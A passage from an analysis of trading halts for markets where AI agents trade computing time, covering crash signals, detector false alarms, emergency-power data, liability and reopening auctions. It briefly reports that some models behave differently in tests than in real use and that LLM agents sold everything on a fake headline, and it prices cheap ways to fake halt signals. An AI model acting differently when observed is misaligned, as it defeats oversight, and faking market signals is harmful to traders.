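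Even a company with a known address may obey an order only nominally. Perez reports that a US court told Apple to let apps link to outside payment methods. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen, and the judge held it in contempt. A halt should be easier to police, because any sale completed after it begins is a breach and would appear in A's records. An auditor would need access to those records, since outsiders can't see them.

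Combining plans covers more of the market than any one of them. If US and EU laws bound A and B, and C's program paused whenever the official signal arrived, 90% of the four-venue market would stop without help from payment companies. If nobody can change C's program, lawmakers couldn't have a pause added to it, but they could forbid companies under their authority to let their agents trade in any smart-contract market that lacks one.

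The same approach gives some control over E and direct deals, because an authority that can't give orders to E may still have authority over the people whose agents trade there. US brokers, for example, may not trade a halted stock even off the exchanges. Suppose that US and EU owners run 80% of the agents on E, that agents there trade with each other at random, and that the law bars these owners from trading hours during a halt. If all of them obey, only the remaining agents can trade with each other, so 4% of E's normal trade continues. If half obey, 36% continues.

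This works less well in a market like C, where agents trade with a pool instead of with each other. A sale there needs only one willing agent, so if half of the owners obeyed, 60% of the selling would continue. The authority would also have to find out who disobeyed. C's public ledger records every trade but not the owner's name, and a direct deal may leave no public record. In a 2011 case about stolen intimate images, the English High Court issued an injunction against people it couldn't identify, but an order against an unknown seller has no effect until it reaches someone who will obey it. Registering agents with the companies that handle their payments would partly solve this problem, but it would also give those companies a record of what everyone's agents buy.

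## Can a halt come in time without being wrong, abused or too long?

Even a halt that every venue obeys can do more harm than the crash. It may begin after prices have hit bottom, stop a healthy market because of a false alarm, or last long after the danger has passed. Reducing one of these risks usually increases another. A program or a very small group has to act on little evidence to stop trading within seconds. A committee or a vote can weigh more evidence and has a better claim to represent the people it stops, but the crash continues while people decide.

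### Signals that a crash among agents has begun

Stock exchanges use price to trigger halts because it is simple and public. But price falls only after selling has begun, and the fall doesn't show what caused it. Researchers have therefore proposed monitoring agents' behavior as well.

The main candidate signals for a halt are a jump in trading between agents, which *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests, and many agents switching sellers at once, which Reid and colleagues would monitor in energy retail. *Distributional AGI Safety* also lists the rate at which agents create new tools, which would probably be more useful for detecting a sudden gain in abilities than for detecting a crash. Another possible signal is a price gap between venues, like the one in the token USDe during the crypto crash of October 2025.

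Each signal has innocent causes, and some are cheap to fake:

| Signal | What it might look like in the cloud-computer example | Innocent cause | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions per minute | A rush of sales on platform A | The start of the working day | Almost nothing for an owner trading with itself |
| Agents switching venues together | Sellers leaving A for smart-contract market C | A cut in C's fees | Low if one owner can register many agents |
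| Price gap between venues | $1.80 on C and $2 on A | Slow payments between venues | About $55 |
| Fall in the average price | $1.80 across A, B and C | News of cheaper chips | About $1,800 |

The last two costs come from the earlier examples in which a seller pushed down C's price. Signals that count agents or transactions are the easiest to fake. Reid and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments moved between linked accounts or back to the payer. A monitor should therefore give more weight to signals that cost money to produce.

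Nobody could calculate most of these signals today, because no one can see the trades on all four venues. Even C's public ledger doesn't show which address belongs to an agent that left A a second earlier. Measuring switching between venues would require both shared trading data and a shared way to recognise agents. Reid and colleagues mention research on mapping which agents influence which others, but say the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist.

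The main obstacle to sharing order data between venues is a lack of incentive. The data is commercially valuable, rivals that pool it may break competition law, and no venue gains enough from a safer market to pay for the monitoring on its own. US stock exchanges share their data because the SEC ordered them to.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises UK financial firms, will extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. Data on near-misses is useful for setting a threshold for halting trading because crashes are too rare to reveal much about where it should be. But the reports will arrive after the event, and a marketplace for computing time would probably not have to file them.

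### What central banks hope to learn from simulated markets

The simulations that the Bank of England is developing with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are a way to study crashes that haven't happened yet. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes simulated portfolio managers, some of which will follow fixed rules while others will be LLM agents. Researchers will compare how the two kinds divide their money under the same conditions, and will study how the LLM agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

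The project's results could improve the triggers for a halt. If LLM agents sell together only when they run on the same model, a high share of trade depending on one model would be an early warning sign. If they sell together whenever they read the same news, a halt authority would need to watch the news instead. But the project's announced aims don't include testing a halt, and managing a portfolio is a different task from buying computing time.

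A related experiment suggests that a halt threshold suited to one type of AI could easily fail with another. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared LLMs with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, where everyone withdraws money because others are withdrawing it. The LLMs were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. Their lower tendency to run is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Wang and Saxena found that three LLMs shown the same fake headline all sold everything.

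Simulations can't measure how often a signal would misfire in a real market, which is the most important number. Some models also behave differently in tests than in real use, as Breeden warned in the speech covered by The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

Experience with autonomous financial agents is still limited. In a survey of UK financial firms published in October 2026, 22% of those that answered the full questionnaire had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. The committee thinks this could happen even if each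 agent works as intended, so a monitor that looked only for malfunctioning agents would miss it.

### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Crashes are so rare that even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cascade of selling happens on one day in 1,000, and a detector checks the market once a day. It catches 99% of cascades and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it would raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones.

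If cascades happen on a fraction *p* of days, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of them and misfires on a fraction *f* of the other days, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Half of the alarms would be real if the detector gave false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary days. Frequent checks make such a low rate much harder to achieve. A detector that checks an always-open market every second makes 86,400 checks a day, so even one error in a million checks would cause a false alarm about every 12 days.

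Requiring two signals to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If a second detector were equally accurate and fully independent, about nine in ten joint alarms would be real. But if it repeated half of the first detector's mistakes, there would still be about five false alarms for every real one. Market signals often give false alarms together because real news can cause a price fall, a rush of transactions and a change of venue at once.

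An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a halt if the halt is cheap enough. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *c* the cost of the halt. Halting is worthwhile when

*qH* > *c*

In the earlier example, a 15-minute halt cost the four venues $1 million and a crash did $10 million of damage. With *q* at one in eleven, halting saves about $900,000 on average, slightly less than the $1 million it costs. But if two-thirds of the delayed orders come back later, the halt costs only about $333,000 and is worth ordering.

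People might not tolerate ten needless halts for each useful one, though. Staff who see many false alarms tend to stop responding, and customers may move to a venue that never halts. This strengthens the case for capping each agent's sales first and stopping trade only if the signal persists.

### How long people take to stop a theft

The best data on the speed of emergency decisions comes from blockchain thefts. Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by scope, meaning how much they stop, and by authority, meaning who can use them. There are five levels of scope:

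| Scope | What stops | In the cloud-computer example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A whole blockchain | Every market on C's blockchain |
| Asset | One token, wherever people use it | The stablecoin that C uses |
| Protocol | One application | All of C |
| Module | One function of an application | Sales of hours on C, but not withdrawals |
| Account | Particular addresses | The agents that are selling fastest |

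The authority to halt trading can belong to key holders, who act with one signature or a fixed number of signatures, to a council with limited powers, or to the community, which decides by vote or a similar process. Combining these three kinds of authority with five scopes gives 15 types of emergency power. Scope determines how many uninvolved people a halt affects, while the kind of authority affects how fast the halt comes and how easily people can challenge it. Treating the two separately lets designers combine a narrow power with a fast trigger instead of choosing between one person who can stop everything and a slow vote.

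Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside ten economic collapses, which caused $61.8 billion of losses that they think no pause could have prevented, and 94 other cases, such as frauds, where nobody could have intervened technically. That left 601 thefts and similar attacks, with losses of $9.6 billion. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of them, and Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome of 52:

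| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain the attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times start from the first credible alert, so they leave out any period before anyone noticed the attack. In a theft from the Ronin blockchain's bridge, that period lasted six days.

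The success figures seem to measure the share of the money saved. Sui's validators froze $162 million of $220 million stolen, and Elem and Talmon score that case at 73%. The slowest method looks best on this measure, but that is misleading because its 87.8% is an average of just five cases (100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%), most of which were recoveries. On Sui and on Gnosis Chain, a smaller group had frozen the money before the vote. Elem and Talmon make the same point, and they moved two cases out of this category after a reviewer questioned it.

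Their preference for councils over key holders is also hard to justify from nine cases, because the two groups responded to different attacks and key holders may have faced the faster ones. The speed ranking is more convincing, because more people usually take longer to agree.

Narrow interventions did at least as well as broad ones. Interventions aimed at an account or module had a median success of 25.8%, compared with 10.0% for those aimed at a protocol or network, and took a median of 90 minutes instead of 114. Average success was much closer, at 43.5% and 40.4%, and far above the medians because most interventions saved little and a few saved nearly everything. Elem and Talmon didn't measure harm to bystanders, so these figures don't show how much of it a narrow halt avoids. The results do suggest that a marketplace could stop sales of one item instead of closing completely and still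 be almost as effective.

Elem and Talmon's data fits trading crashes less well. It excludes collapses such as that of the stablecoin Terra and its companion token Luna, which was more like a market crash than a theft is. Even the fastest human response in the data would be too slow to stop a crash. The pound's worst fall in 2016 took less than a minute, and the heaviest selling of the 2010 Flash Crash lasted about 13 minutes.

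### The cost of a slow halt and the cost of a false one

Elem and Talmon also propose a formula for choosing between these designs. For each kind of incident, the designer estimates its probability, the damage it does per hour, the hours before a halt takes effect and the disruption that the halt causes. The expected cost of a design is

standing cost + sum of [probability × (hours × damage per hour + disruption)]

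The standing cost is the value a protocol loses because users distrust the power to stop it, even if nobody ever uses that power.

Suppose a market has a 10% chance of an incident each year, which does $10 million of damage an hour until someone stops it, and a halt causes $2 million of disruption. Using response times in line with the study, and three days for a vote, the yearly costs before standing costs are:

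| Who can halt | Hours to act | Damage plus disruption | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 0.5 | $5 million + $2 million | $0.7 million |
| Council | 1.25 | $12.5 million + $2 million | $1.45 million |
| Vote | 72 | $720 million + $2 million | $72.2 million |

The council costs $750,000 a year more than the key holders, but it is still the better choice if users' distrust of the key holders costs the market more than that. For a protocol worth $100 million, that threshold is 0.75% of its value a year.

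This comparison depends on a number nobody can measure well. Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost by multiplying a protocol's market value by a discount rate and by one minus a sentiment score, which runs from −1 for hostile to +1 for favourable. They scored 271 posts with a program that rates the tone of words, and the average was +0.028, almost neutral. Posts about the lending protocol Liqwid's pause during a flash crash averaged +0.204, while general Twitter discussion of emergency pauses averaged −0.128. Moving from the lower score to the higher would cut the standing cost by 29%, but the Liqwid score is based on 20 posts. Elem and Talmon advise treating such costs as aids to thinking, not as quantities a designer can estimate confidently.

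The formula needs two changes before it can describe a trading halt. One is to allow for damage that isn't spread evenly over three days. If a crash does all $10 million of its damage in 15 minutes, the key holders, the council and the voters all act too late. Each design then costs $1.2 million a year, compared with $1 million for no halt at all, because the halt adds $2 million of disruption after the damage is done. An automatic breaker that acted within a minute would limit the damage to about $0.7 million and cost about $0.27 million a year.

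The formula counts disruption only when there is a real incident, so the other change is to add false alarms. A breaker that misfires on 1% of days halts trading by mistake 3.65 times a year. At $2 million each, those halts cost $7.3 million a year, far more than having no halt. The breaker would be worthwhile only if it misfired no more than about once every 2.7 years. Alternatively, designers could make each halt cheaper. If a halt caused only $100,000 of disruption, a breaker that misfired on 1% of days would cost about $0.44 million a year in total, less than half the cost of having no halt.

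Keeping halts short is one of the easiest ways to reduce that harm. A hospital that can't rent a computer loses more with every minute, although Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a single shock and argue that a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause, which may be true of a theft. Because some losses grow with time, an automatic trigger should be able to stop trading for only a few minutes, and people should decide whether to extend the halt. The trigger can then be fast without being very accurate, and the council no longer has to act before the crash.

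### Ways to profit from a halt

An outsider can abuse an automatic breaker by setting it off, as a competitor could on C for about $55. The people who control a discretionary halt can abuse it in other ways. If a council takes an hour to gather signatures, its members know for that hour that trading is likely to stop. Any of them could sell on a venue the halt won't cover, or tell an employer to. A member whose company is profiting from the fall could also delay signing.

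Councils could reduce this risk by barring members and their employers from trading the item, recording when each member learned of the problem, and publishing the record afterwards. Automatic triggers don't give anyone private warning, but public ones bring the magnet effect. No design removes both problems, but a short automatic halt reduces what traders gain from either, because those who get out early avoid only a few minutes' wait.

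Users also can't object to a power they don't know exists. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added similar functions with fairly minor changes. An agent marketplace could publish every halt power in a form that agents can read, naming who holds it, what it covers and how long a halt can last. Owners could then tell their agents to avoid venues where one person can stop trading indefinitely.

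Elem and Talmon draw further limits from constitutional rules for states of emergency, which require officials to use their powers as a last resort, on a clear legal basis, in proportion to the danger and only to restore normal conditions. Under these rules, a council facing a faulty price feed could halt trade in cloud-computer hours, but it couldn't use the halt to expel a troublesome customer or change the market's fees.

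### Liability for a wrongful halt

The person deciding whether to halt trading will also think about lawsuits. If one alarm in eleven is real and whoever orders a wrongful halt must pay its $1 million cost, each halt costs that person about $0.9 million on average. Preventing a $10 million crash earns that person nothing, so they will wait. If the law instead made them pay only for crashes they failed to stop, they would halt at every alarm.

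US stock exchanges largely avoid this problem because courts protect them from lawsuits when they act as regulators. In December 2003 Nasdaq halted trading in Corinthian Colleges after its share price plunged, then cancelled trades made during the plunge. A trading firm sued, and in *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005) a federal appeals court held that the exchange was immune. In 2013 a judge applied similar protection to Nasdaq's decision not to halt trading in Facebook's shares on their troubled first day, but let claims about its software go ahead. Because an automatic trigger is software, an agent marketplace that uses one might have legal protection for a poor decision about halting but not for a bug in the trigger.

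Platforms A and B aren't regulators, so they would need a statute or customer contracts to protect them from liability. Contracts can't cover everyone, since a business whose software stops because its supplier couldn't buy computing time may never have signed A's terms. A statute could protect the people on duty from personal liability for reasonable mistakes if they follow published criteria in good faith. It could also create a fund, financed by a small fee on trades, to pay victims of a mistaken halt for some of their losses.

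It is also unclear who pays when ordinary trades by agents go wrong. The Financial Policy Committee listed liability and compensation among the unresolved issues, according to Business Quarter. Financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A record of these details would also help settle claims after a halt, for example by showing whether an agent had accepted a deal before trading stopped.

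### Expiry dates and later review

A time limit on each halt, such as 15 minutes, keeps a mistaken halt from lasting, while a time limit on the power to halt, such as a year, keeps a group from holding that power after users have lost confidence in it. The limit on the power can also leave a market defenceless, as it did with Balancer's older pools.

Elem and Talmon recommend that a power to pause code should end only when the protocol meets stated security conditions, such as a long period in which bug bounties turn up nothing critical. They also think councils should need regular reauthorisation. But renewal can become a formality, as in their example of Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. A renewal vote would be a more serious test if the council first had to publish every halt it had ordered, every alarm it had ignored and what happened next.

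The Cardano blockchain has a council that users can dismiss, although it checks proposals against a constitution and does not halt trade. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, describe an interim committee of seven members with a term of about a year. Removing it takes at least 67% of the votes of users' elected representatives and 51% of the votes of the operators who run the network. Proposals that need the committee's approval then have to wait until voters elect another. A halt council would need a different default, because a crash could come before its replacement was elected. The automatic breaker could keep working in the meantime, and trading would resume when the breaker's time limit ran out.

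Reviewers need a standard for judging halts. Elem and Talmon proposed one for Gnosis Chain that sets thresholds in advance for factors such as the type of attack and the share of the blockchain's funds at risk, then combines them into a published score. An agent marketplace could do the same with the size of the price fall, the number of venues affected and the harm to outsiders. Reviewers should apply the score to what the council knew when it acted, because if only one alarm in eleven is real, even a correct decision to halt will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

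### Reopening and the lesson of 24 August 2015

Halts can interfere with the prices that a recovery depends on, as happened in the US market on 24 August 2015. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5% in the first minutes of trading, too little to trip the market-wide breaker. But the price bands on individual stocks and funds did trip, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 of them that day.

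Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because trading firms buy the fund when it falls below that value and sell the shares it holds. They can't do this safely if some of those shares have no current price. For example, a fund might hold equal dollar amounts of 100 stocks, 20 of which have stopped trading. If those 20 could reopen anywhere within 10% of their last price, the fund's value is uncertain by up to 2%. A firm that normally trades for a profit of a tenth of a percent will stay away until the fund's price is far below the estimated value of its holdings.

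One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% that morning, although the index was never down much more than 5%. The halts were only part of the reason. NYSE also opened many stocks late, so the price bands did not cause all of the missing prices.

Bad reopening prices prolonged the disruption. The exchanges based the new price band on the price at which a fund reopened, even if that price was far too low. A fund worth $95 that reopened at $75 under a 5% band would pause again when it reached $78.75. If it reopened at that price and kept rising, it would pause four times in all before it got back to $95, for at least five minutes each time.

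The exchanges later changed the procedure. Other venues must now wait for the listing exchange's reopening auction, which has its own price limits. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within those limits, the exchange extends the pause and widens them a little.

Venues A and B could use the same method in a joint auction for cloud-computer hours. Suppose trading stopped at $1.80 and the auction can set a price up to 9 cents away from that, plus another 9 cents after each five-minute extension. If hours are worth $2 and buyers have learned that the feed was wrong, the auction needs two extensions, or ten minutes, to reach that price. If the price has to fall to $1.40, it needs four, or 20 minutes. Wider steps would shorten the wait but allow a larger pricing error.

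Halting trade in one good could also remove a price that sellers of other goods need. If an authority halted trade in computing time but left web hosting open, hosting companies' agents would have to quote prices without knowing their main cost. Some would stop selling, and others might sell at a loss. The authority could halt trade in closely linked goods together, but this would stop more healthy trade. It could instead publish an estimated price for computing time, based on the orders waiting in the auction. This would be less disruptive, as long as agents treated the estimate as provisional.

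Agents also need current information when they resume trading. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that trading resume only after someone has classified the anomaly, but a halt could then last indefinitely if the cause is hard to find. A fixed end time avoids that, though trading might restart while the faulty feed still reports $0.20. Before the auction, the venues could cancel agents' sell orders from before the halt and require each agent's owner or software to confirm them against a corrected price. An agent that still relied only on the faulty feed would then have to stay out while the others traded.
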